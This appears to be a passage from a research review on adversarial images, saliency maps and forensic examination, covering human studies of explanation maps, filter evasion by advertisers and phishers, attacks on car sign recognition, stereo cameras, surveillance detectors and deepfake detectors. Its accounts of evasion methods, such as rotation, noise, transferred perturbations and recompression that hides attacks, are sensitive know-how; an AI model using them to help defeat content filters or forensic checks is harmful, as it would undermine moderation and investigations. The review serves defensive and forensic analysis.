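Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each for *HIVE*. They hid the class labels so that people had to rely on the explanations, and they used no adversarially perturbed images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps on bird photographs, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

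In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its map, and picked the correct one. Guessing would give 25%.

| Grad-CAM maps | Birds: model right | Birds: model wrong | ImageNet: model right | ImageNet: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the class the model had chosen | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

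When the model was wrong about a bird, participants could often tell which class it had chosen, but they did little better than chance at picking the correct class. The maps therefore helped them identify the model's answer but not decide whether to trust it. The "model wrong" columns are the relevant ones for attacked images.

Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance, not with a group that saw no maps, because people without labels or maps would have had no basis for choosing. The studies therefore don't measure how much a map adds to what a viewer already knows. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking participants to rate vague qualities on fine scales. It mainly criticises HIVE's tests of a different kind of explanation, built from fragments of example images. The four-way choice with Grad-CAM maps doesn't depend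 on such ratings.

Both teams checked whether maps that overlapped the object better were more useful to people. Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship, and Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22. The overlap scores in many before-and-after studies are therefore a poor guide to how useful a map will be to people.

### Generated and manipulated faces

More recent studies have focused on images made or altered by generative AI, which people are poor at recognising without help. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users averaged 54% accuracy on a deliberately difficult set of real and generated pictures. *Is this real?* found that people were no better than chance on faces and tended to call fake ones real. Newer generators don't always make the task harder, according to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026).

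*The impact of neural network visualizations on user decision making*, a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, tested whether heatmaps help people spot fake faces. One group judged faces unaided, another saw a detector's score, and a third saw the score with a Grad-CAM++ heatmap. The thesis measured performance with F1, which combines the share of fakes that people catch with the share of their "fake" answers that are right. The unaided group had an F1 of 67%, and the detector's help didn't significantly improve F1 overall. If half the faces were fake, someone who answered "fake" every time would also get 67%, so the unaided group's result may not reflect much skill.

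*LayLens* (2025) describes a tool that made most participants more confident, but gives no evidence that it improved their accuracy. The tool gives a simplified explanation of why an image may be a deepfake, next to a plausible reconstruction of the original. Of 15 participants, 80% felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. They saw only manipulated images, and the survey results don't include a test of whether they could tell these from real ones. In HIVE, by contrast, participants learned how they had done, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

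In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to mark signs of AI generation in 52 fake pictures and compared the marks with 16 kinds of map. When people marked a human figure, they mostly chose the face and hands. The maps matched people's marks best in pictures without human figures. When Poletti and colleagues grouped the marks by the reason people gave, the highest average similarity between marks and maps for any single reason was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. They infer that the detectors rely on combinations of low-level features rather than on the single flaws people describe.

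This measures whether a map looks sensible to people, not whether it helps them. A detector might correctly respond to a faint texture in the sky, and its map would score badly because nobody had marked the sky. Poletti and colleagues leave aside whether the maps describe the detector accurately, arguing that the inventors of each method had already established this. That is too generous, because attackers can easily manipulate several of these maps.

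The best evidence in favour of maps comes from inspection work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports two preregistered experiments in which domain experts made better decisions with heatmaps than with an AI system that gave only its prediction. In visual inspection, a heatmap can direct an expert to a fault, which the expert can then examine before deciding. An expert could check a visible adversarial patch in the same way, but not a faint perturbation, because the highlighted area would look normal.

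### The missing trial

A limited search found no controlled study in which examiners used saliency or attention maps to identify adversarial images without having the original. Nobody appears to know how often an examiner would say that a map "looks wrong" when the image is adversarial, or how often when it is clean. Without both rates, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the examiner's opinion, however experienced the examiner is.

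The results with lay participants don't show what trained examiners could do. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with images resembling television static, participants improved over only eight trials. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* recommends special training for people who use AI in forensic work, and training might help with maps too. It might also make examiners more confident without making them more accurate, so a study would have to measure both confidence and accuracy.

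A trial of whether maps help people detect altered images would show examiners one image at a time and ask whether someone had altered it. Only some of the examiners would see maps. The clean images would have to include many that the classifier got wrong, since otherwise examiners could succeed just by noticing a wrong label. Some of the altered images would have to come from joint attacks, which keep the map close to the clean image's map, because an examiner who has learned to look for misplaced maps may take a normal-looking map as a sign that the image is genuine.

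## Observations of deployed systems and real incidents

Offenders alter images to get past automated filters. In the best-documented cases, they used visible blur, noise, stickers and rotation, and researchers who looked for computed perturbations among the altered images found none. Most information about computed perturbations on deployed products comes from researchers' tests, demonstrations and press coverage, which often goes beyond what anyone tested.

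### Altered images on live platforms

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 images in 2018 from two Chinese platforms, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblog service Sina Weibo. Both prohibit explicit images. The researchers were looking for pornographic advertisements that someone had altered to evade filters. Their program, Malèna, works as follows:

1. Keep only images that contain text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell customers where to go.
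2. Find each person in the image and outline the body.
3. Run a classifier trained on explicit pictures on each person separately, because the advertiser has to leave something explicit recognisable.
4. Run four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, on the images that the classifier flags. Report those that at least one filter misses.

Malèna flagged 4,353 images, or about one in 930 of the full collection. In a test on 250 altered advertisements and 250 other images, it found 85% of the advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the other images (8.4%). At that false-positive rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 images in the full collection, so the test images must have been much harder to classify than typical uploads. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the 4,353 were mistakes, although Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 as confirmed.

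| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the body, for example with a sticker | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour change, such as conversion to grey | 3.7% |
| Texture, such as a brick pattern | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combine several alterations. They also partly reflect one group's habits, since a single campaign accounted for 1,325 of the images, and 1,238 of those were variants of the same picture.

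Yahoo's filter caught 39.7% of the images, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.9% and Clarifai's 28.5%, while 35.6% of the images passed all four. These rates understate the filters' performance because Malèna reported an image only if at least one filter had missed it, which excluded altered advertisements that all four caught.

Yuan and colleagues also altered 250 ordinary explicit pictures themselves and ran Google's and Yahoo's filters on the results. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect, but rotating it by 90 or 180 made little difference. A green tint hid pictures better than a red one, probably because red is closer to skin colour. An advertiser could find either trick by trial and error.

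They then inspected the altered images for any that looked almost untouched and still passed all four filters, and found none. To check that Malèna could have found such images, they computed 200 with the Carlini-Wagner attack on Yahoo's filter. All 200 passed that filter, and Malèna flagged 196. This is good evidence that advertisers on these platforms made little use of such attacks in 2018. However, attacks transfer unevenly between models, so a perturbation computed for Yahoo's openly available model might well have failed against the other three filters, and the search would then have excluded it.

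Nobody used a saliency or attention map to find these images. Malèna looked for the contact details and the body, the two things an advertiser has to leave visible. To explain why Yahoo's filter missed some alterations, the researchers compared its first-layer outputs (which are not saliency maps) for original and altered pictures, and saw that the alterations had degraded the edges.

Yuan and colleagues' results from China may not apply elsewhere. In a smaller check of 80,000 Twitter images, they found only six altered advertisements. They suggest that strict censorship gives advertisers in China more reason to disguise their pictures.

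### Phishing pages and attackers who guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether real attackers use the attacks that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, and the company's experts had to sort these by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

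This sample would probably have missed the most successful computed attacks. It contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary, but an attacker who can compute gradients can keep altering a page until the detector is confidently wrong, as the $\kappa$ setting in the Carlini-Wagner attack allows. The company would have had no reason to send such a page to its experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their presentation that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

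Offenders have plausible reasons to prefer simpler methods to adversarial perturbations. The first layers of Facebook's spam system block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The system's verdict draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change to an image helped. These conditions would make the black-box attacks that NIST describes as needing fewer than 1,000 queries much harder to run.

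Attackers can also use expertise instead of computation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

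Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide a larger and somewhat newer sample in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested seven detectors, most of which compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, on up to 451,514 phishing sites collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They also examined 6,000 detection failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the logo or changed its colour, and one had replaced the lower-case "facebook" logo with capitals in a different font.

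Ji and colleagues also report that attackers were "directly attacking the model pipelines". Their example is removing the login form from a page, which is not an adversarial perturbation of an image. Ji and colleagues tested computed perturbations on logos, but they made these themselves.

As with the advertisements, people found these pages without saliency or attention maps. The addresses came from an industry clearing house for phishing reports, a program grouped similar screenshots, and two researchers labelled the groups. The crawler could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million reported addresses, and the list excluded phishing pages that nobody reported.

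### Tests of commercial traffic-sign recognition

Researchers can test a product with computed patterns even if no offender has ever used them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used such patterns to try to make each of four recent car models miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. These cars show the driver the signs they recognise.

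The researchers reproduced three published attacks, computed each on two publicly available object detectors, and printed the results as stickers for the signs. This gave 30 combinations, with the two signs counted separately for the car that recognised both. They tested each combination three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather.

| Car and sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Attacks that worked, out of 6 |
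|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks moved from one model to another. One of the three attacks had previously fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

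Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are $n$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability $p$, the chances are

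$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time fools the car on only 35% of drives, because it must work every time. An attack that produces a false sign 10% of the time succeeds on 65% of drives, because it has to work only once. Real moments aren't independent, since a sticker that works in one video frame will probably work in the next, so this example exaggerates the gap between success at each moment and success over a whole drive. But Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with apparent success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less on their own measure, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

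Memory of stop signs doesn't explain the pattern in the table, though. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. Differences between the academic models and the cars' own models probably matter at least as much.

The individual failures are also weak evidence, because an attack that works on half of all drives has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign.

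Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car with sign recognition from five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

The researchers judged success by what the car displayed to the driver. Because they had no access to the car's model, they could have computed a gradient or Grad-CAM map only for the public detector used to design the sticker. An inspector could find the sticker more easily by looking at the sign than by using such a map.

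### Stripes that change the distance

Some attacks on deployed vision systems don't cause a wrong label or a missed object. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes patterns that make a system misjudge how far away an object is. The affected systems use stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras placed side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so

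$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. To find $d$, the software looks for the position in the second picture that best matches each point in the first. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, the cost $C$ of a poor match at point $x$ is almost the same at regular intervals:

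$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns) \quad \text{for any whole number } n .$$

Suppose the focal length $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 centimetres apart. An object 10 metres away then shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. If it has stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, shifts of 20 and 4 pixels match equally well and give distances of 6 and 30 metres, respectively.

In a driving test, a University of Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They worked in simulation and at a controlled test site, so this was a research test rather than a real incident. The university's account gives no error sizes or success rates.

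Repeating a pattern may not be enough to distort a distance estimate. When *DepthVanish* only repeated a pattern inside a patch, the estimate was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. The Florida team's result may differ because of its pattern, sensors or algorithms. *DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack on stereo cameras and drones, may also fail on vehicles that check for obstacles with lidar or radar.

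Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so a wrong distance isn't evidence of tampering. A saliency map probably wouldn't help much either. The system is supposed to use the back of the vehicle to estimate its distance, so a map that highlighted the pattern there could look normal. For conventional algorithms, the team's defence is software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the algorithm from choosing the wrong match.

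### Clothing that hides people from detectors

Adversarial clothing carries a visible pattern, trained much like the patches described earlier, that makes an object detector miss the wearer. Hackaday's *The Cloak of Invisibility Against Image Recognition* (2019) describes a printed patch that confused the object detector YOLOv2. It adds that printing the pattern on a T-shirt would make people invisible to surveillance systems, a much broader claim than a result on one model can support. Hackaday's *Render Yourself Invisible to AI with This Adversarial Sweater of Doom* (2022) is more careful, despite its title. It explains that University of Maryland researchers designed their sweater to probe detectors for weaknesses, not to make a practical cloak.

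The best-known recent example is a brightly patterned shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, who made it in response to police cameras with behaviour-recognition software at Kottbusser Tor, a public square in the city. Weckert (2026) writes in *Digital Camouflage* that he trained the pattern with open-source code from an earlier research project and tested it on YOLO. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he describes repeatedly showing the detector a pattern, measuring its confidence score for the person, and adjusting the pattern.

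In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter held the shirt in front of himself and saw the box labelled "PERSON" disappear from the screen, then come back when he took the shirt away. This is good evidence that the shirt can work on that detector under those conditions. But holding up any shirt hides part of the body, and the reporter doesn't mention trying an ordinary one for comparison.

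Weckert gives no success rate. He warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that nobody outside can verify whether a government system would react the same way. Press and publicity texts have often been less cautious:

- Ars Electronica's *Digital Camouflage*, an exhibition text, calls it "a textile that makes you invisible to AI".
- Yanko Design's *AI Surveillance Cameras Can't See Through This Jacket* makes a general claim in its title that a test on one family of detectors can't support.
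- Edwards (2026), in *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, has a broad headline but repeats Weckert's limits in the article.

Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* presents knitwear by the company Cap_able as a way to fool facial recognition. Cap_able tests the knitwear with YOLO, which detects people but doesn't identify them. A garment that makes YOLO miss a person might not stop a facial recognition system from recognising the wearer's uncovered face.

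Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, quotes a description of the shirt's pattern as one that "draws the algorithm's attention" while lowering its confidence in the wearer. The procedure Weckert describes measures only the confidence. A saliency map could test whether the pattern draws attention, but none of these accounts includes one. The audience discovers the effect by seeing a person on the screen without a box, and the pattern is plainly visible.

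### Attacks that nobody counts

A successful invisible perturbation would be easy to mistake for an ordinary error. An explicit photograph that gets past a filter looks the same to a moderator whether the filter made an ordinary mistake or someone perturbed the image to fool it. Filters often misclassify unaltered pictures, so the moderator has little reason to investigate. The known cases therefore overrepresent alterations that people can see, and the absence of invisible ones from the record is weaker evidence against their use than it seems.

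Companies also keep much of what they know private. Apruzzese and colleagues don't name the firm that supplied their phishing data, describing it only as well known. Wang and colleagues agreed with the car makers not to reveal which models they had tested, so owners can't find out whether their model was the vulnerable one. *3D Adversarial Camouflage* describes a company's work on vehicle patterns that evade object detectors, but a non-disclosure agreement covers the specifics.

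Demonstrations have the opposite bias and overrepresent successful attacks, because a shirt that fails to fool a camera rarely makes the news. Research papers may partly share this bias. The failures of published attacks on commercial cars became known only when Wang and colleagues tested several attacks on several cars and reported every result.

The evidence from real attackers is also getting old, covering 2018 for the altered advertisements and 2021 to 2023 for phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, and adding blur or leaving out a logo took little effort and often worked. If filters get better at handling these tricks, computed perturbations may become more attractive to attackers. Such perturbations have also become easier to make, at least for models that anyone can download, as Weckert's use of free research code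 shows.

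## Forensic examination: what a map can contribute to a finding of tampering

A platform that checks uploads with a detector needs to know how many of its flags will be correct. An examiner with one disputed photograph can run the same detector, but needs a measure of how strongly the result supports the claim that someone altered that photograph.

### Screening and casework

DetectViT, the detector for hidden triggers described earlier, flagged 96% of the images altered by one attack and 3% of clean ones. Suppose a platform with those rates receives a million images, of which 100 are altered:

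| | Altered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 29,997 | 30,093 |
| Passed | 4 | 969,903 | 969,907 |

Only 96 of the 30,093 flags, or about 0.3%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Neekhara (2021) similarly notes in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* that faked videos are hard to detect partly because they are so rare among all videos.

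Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on what proportion of the images are altered. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend reporting it when altered images are rare, but about half of their own test images were altered. On a test like that, a detector that flags 96% of altered images and 3% of unaltered ones has a precision of 97%.

In casework, the examiner starts from the likelihood ratio, which is 0.96/0.03 = 32. It updates the odds that the image is altered:

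$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times 32 .$$

| Probability of alteration before the flag | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (the platform above) | 0.3% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% (even odds) | 97% |

The starting probability of tampering has to come from other evidence, such as who had the file and what they stood to gain. An examiner who reports "97% likely to be altered" has assumed even starting odds, perhaps without noticing. Reporting the likelihood ratio of 32 leaves the starting odds to the court or whoever is deciding the case.

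The ratio is uncertain because DetectViT's false-positive rate varied with the photographs used to set its thresholds. If DetectViT still caught 96% of altered images at each of the false-positive rates reported earlier, the ratio could range from about 10 to 600.

### When the measured rates don't fit the case

A likelihood ratio of 32 means that the map result is 32 times as likely for an image altered by the tested attack as for a clean image like those in the test. If someone used a different attack, the ratio may be far too high.

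Jain and colleagues describe a detector that sorts face photographs into clean, attacked and accidentally noisy. On one collection, it recognised 99.5% of PGD images and misjudged 0.48% of clean ones, a ratio of about 207. A version trained on a second collection, without examples of PGD or Carlini-Wagner attacks, recognised 95.1% of PGD images and misjudged 8.1% of clean ones, a ratio of about 12. Its ratio for Carlini-Wagner images was about 10. These ratios are lower limits, because the detector may have labelled some of the misjudged clean images noisy rather than attacked.

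A normal result loses its value even faster than a flag does. At the original rates, the detector passes 97% of clean images and 4% of altered ones, so a pass is about 24 times as probable for a clean image. That looks like good evidence of authenticity. But suppose that only half of the people who might have altered such an image would have used the tested attack, and the rest would have used methods that the detector flags no more often than clean images:

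| | Everyone uses the tested attack | Half use something undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 96% | 49.5% |
| Ratio in favour of alteration after a flag | 32 | 16.5 |
| Ratio in favour of a clean image after a pass | 24 | 1.9 |

A flag becomes about half as strong as evidence of tampering, and a pass becomes only weak evidence that the image is unaltered. If an image was equally likely to be altered or unaltered before the test, a pass would still leave a 34% chance that it was altered, compared with 4% in the first case.

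A normal map doesn't authenticate an image, because an altered image can produce one too. The joint attacks described earlier kept the map for the wrong label close to the clean map. Duplicating a figure in a crowd scene may also leave the map highlighting exactly the regions it should.

### Attacks on forensic classifiers

Some classifiers that attackers want to fool are forensic tools. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a network that separates synthetic images from real photographs. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.0005 when they had full access to it, and to 0.22 when they didn't. An AUC of 0.0005 means the network scored almost every synthetic image as more likely to be real than almost every real photograph.

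Newer detectors have the same weakness. The benchmark *RAID* (2025, no relation to the earlier detector of that name) contains 216,000 attacked images, made by averaging the loss over seven detectors:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta_m).$$

A perturbation that fools all seven is more likely to fool an eighth. The table gives the AUC of five detectors that other groups trained and that were not used in the attack.

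| Detector | Clean images | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

These figures probably overstate the damage a typical forger could do, because the benchmark also perturbs the real photographs so that they look generated. A forger would usually have no reason to do that.

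The attack also worked on a commercial service. In 2023 a generated picture spread on social media and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine's detector classified it as fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers added a perturbation computed on a different detector, Sightengine's detector classified the picture as real with 91% confidence. This is one example, and the benchmark's wider test of commercial detectors used only 50 real images and 50 pairs of clean and attacked images.

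A detector's wrong verdict is weak evidence of an adversarial perturbation, because detectors also fail without one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, found that ordinary image processing often changed the verdicts of six current detectors, and that some of them also missed many generated images that had not been processed.

The benchmark also shows why an examiner needs the model that the image was made to fool. Perturbations computed for one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of other CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or less at a budget of 16/255. Two convolutional detectors kept an AUC of at least 0.93 on the same images. An examiner who ran one of those two would probably see a correct verdict and an unremarkable map, even though the image had fooled its target.

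Recompression can hide an attack in the same way. The benchmark measures an attack by the percentage drop in AUC, here at a budget of 8/255 and with the tested detector left out of the attack:

| Treatment of the attacked image | Three CLIP-based detectors | Four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75–94% | 48–73% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 21–49% | 48–55% |
| Shrinking to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging again | 9–38% | 6–56% |

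JPEG compression removed much of the perturbation's effect on the CLIP-based detectors but less of its effect on the others. The remaining drop includes any loss of performance caused by the compression or resizing itself, so the perturbation may have survived less well than the table suggests. The file as originally uploaded is therefore much better evidence than a copy downloaded from a platform, which may no longer fool any detector.

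### Using maps to protect deepfake detectors

Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, tested whether maps can reveal such attacks. When a deepfake detector calls a face real, their system computes a map of that decision and gives both the face and the map to a second network, which decides whether someone has attacked the image. They trained the second network only on PGD images with a budget of 16/255. The plain gradient map did best, with these accuracies:

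| Attack | On EfficientNetB4ST | On XceptionNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (used in training) | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| Fast gradient | 93.1% | 85.7% |
| APGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size | 94.4% | 67.3% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Square, which tries random square changes | 62.3% | 82.2% |

The average accuracy across attacks is 87.46%, but an examiner can't use that figure without knowing which attack was used. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images, and errors were equally common in both, the 99.6% accuracy for PGD would mean a likelihood ratio of about 250, and the 62.3% for Square would mean about 1.7. An examiner who used the PGD figure for an image altered by Square would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 150.

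To test how much the map mattered, Pinhasov and colleagues replaced it with a black image. Accuracy on PGD images fell from 99.6% to 89.2% for EfficientNetB4ST and from 90.6% to 53.1% for XceptionNet. They conclude that the maps are pivotal. But they took the maps away from a network trained to use them, which was bound to lower its accuracy to some extent. A network trained on faces alone might have learned to do without maps, but they don't report training one. The 89.2% suggests that the face contains much of the signal.

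The test images also came from only ten videos, so thousands of frames provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Pinhasov and colleagues also tested the second network on attacks against a deepfake detector it hadn't been trained for. The average accuracy with the plain gradient map was 81.95%. Many of the figures in one direction, including all four for the fast gradient attack, match the same-detector results to two decimal places. This suggests a labelling or copying error, so I wouldn't rely on that average.

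Informed attackers did much better. When they used PGD against both the deepfake detector and the second network, the system's frame-level accuracy fell to 0% for XceptionNet and 0.16% for EfficientNetB4ST. When they used PGD only to keep the map close to its pre-attack version, accuracy was 0.24% for XceptionNet but 98.6% for EfficientNetB4ST. Pinhasov and colleagues argue that a real attacker wouldn't have this access. Someone attacking a published tool would have it, though someone uploading videos to a large platform may not.

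The choice of map also affects how long screening takes. On XceptionNet, the system took 222 milliseconds per image without a map, 265 with a plain gradient map and 3,640 with integrated gradients. Checking a million images one after another would take about three days with the gradient map and six weeks with integrated gradients.

### Whether the map marks the manipulated region

If a map is to help explain a deepfake finding, its bright area should ideally show where someone changed the face. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, tested a related question, which is whether the bright area drives the detector's decision:

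1. Take a fake face that the detector has correctly recognised and compute a map.
2. Divide the face into segments and pick the three with the highest values.
3. Perturb only those segments by up to 16/255, using queries to the detector to steer the change.
4. Count how often the detector still recognises the fake.

A better map should pick segments that give the attack more influence. The table shows the detector's accuracy before and after the attack on 1,270 images for each kind of fake:

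| Kind of fake | Before | Segments chosen by LIME | Segments chosen by Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes (face replaced) | 97.8% | 24.5% | 57.1% |
| Face2Face (expression transferred) | 97.7% | 48.4% | 73.7% |
| FaceSwap (face replaced using graphics) | 98.2% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
| NeuralTextures (mouth altered) | 92.4% | 19.7% | 43.2% |

Tsigos and colleagues recommend LIME, which was the best of five methods in almost every setting. But LIME had an advantage because it built its map from the same segments that the attack later used, while the other maps had to be averaged over those segments. Under an earlier test, which takes the map from the real photograph behind each fake, another method, SOBOL, usually did best. Tsigos and colleagues also don't report attacking randomly chosen segments, so we can't tell how much of the drop would have occurred with random segments too.

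None of this shows that the map marks the manipulated region. A detector could recognise a replaced mouth from a mismatch at the chin, and an accurate map would then highlight the chin. Tsigos and colleagues compared the maps with the altered areas only by eye, on four images. LIME's maps matched the altered areas in all four. RISE, which masks random parts of the image, highlighted irrelevant or unaltered areas in three and missed the altered areas in the fourth.

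*Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022) proposes testing maps on videos whose altered region is known exactly. It takes a real video and its fake, and builds a version in which only the eyes, nose or mouth comes from the fake. One of its measures is the share of the map's 100 most relevant pixels that fall inside the altered region. If the mouth fills 5% of the picture, a random map would score about 5%, so a score of 60% would be informative even if the map didn't cover the whole mouth.

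This design would suit forensic validation well, but it tests maps of a deepfake detector, and an adversarial perturbation spread over the whole picture has no small altered region to find.

### Pixel statistics and edit localisation

An examiner can also look for traces in the pixels. Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, looks for such traces because hiding a message, like creating an adversarial image, requires many tiny changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) noted that nobody seemed to have applied such established forensic methods to adversarial images.

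*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies steganalysis, the detection of hidden data, to adversarial images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and a perturbation disturbs that pattern. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 100, 101, 102 and 103. Subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives −1, −1 and −1. If an attack adds 1 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 1 from the others, the values become 101, 100, 103 and 102, and the differences become 1, −3 and 1. Each pixel has changed by only one level, but the values no longer rise steadily.

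The simpler of the two methods counts how often each sequence of three differences occurs, keeping only differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sequences. It averages the counts once over the horizontal and vertical directions and once over the diagonals, for 686 measurements. The larger method first predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps the error, called the noise residual, from which it produces 34,671 measurements.

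Liu and colleagues then use gradients to decide where to look. They compute the gradient map for $L$ randomly chosen target labels $y_i$, rescale each map and average them:

$$P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{norm}\big(|\nabla_x J(x, y_i)|\big).$$

An attacker would probably change the pixels with large values in $P$, so the detector gives their residuals more weight. This is a sensible use of a gradient map because it doesn't assume that the map looks wrong on an altered image, but it requires access to the target model.

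They assume the attack is known when using their detector. In practice, they suggest running a separate detector for each common attack, which adds false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 3% of clean images would together flag about 14%, if their errors were independent. They also argue that attackers can't directly apply the methods that defeat neural-network detectors, since their detector isn't a neural network. This protection is limited because an attacker can still train a substitute or keep trying images until one passes.

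Image statistics don't always outperform maps. In trials by Sun and colleagues, they did much worse than attention on Carlini-Wagner images. Recompression and resizing change the relationships between neighbouring pixels, so they can erase the traces of an attack or create patterns that cause a false detection. The error rates therefore have to come from images with a processing history similar to that of the image being examined.

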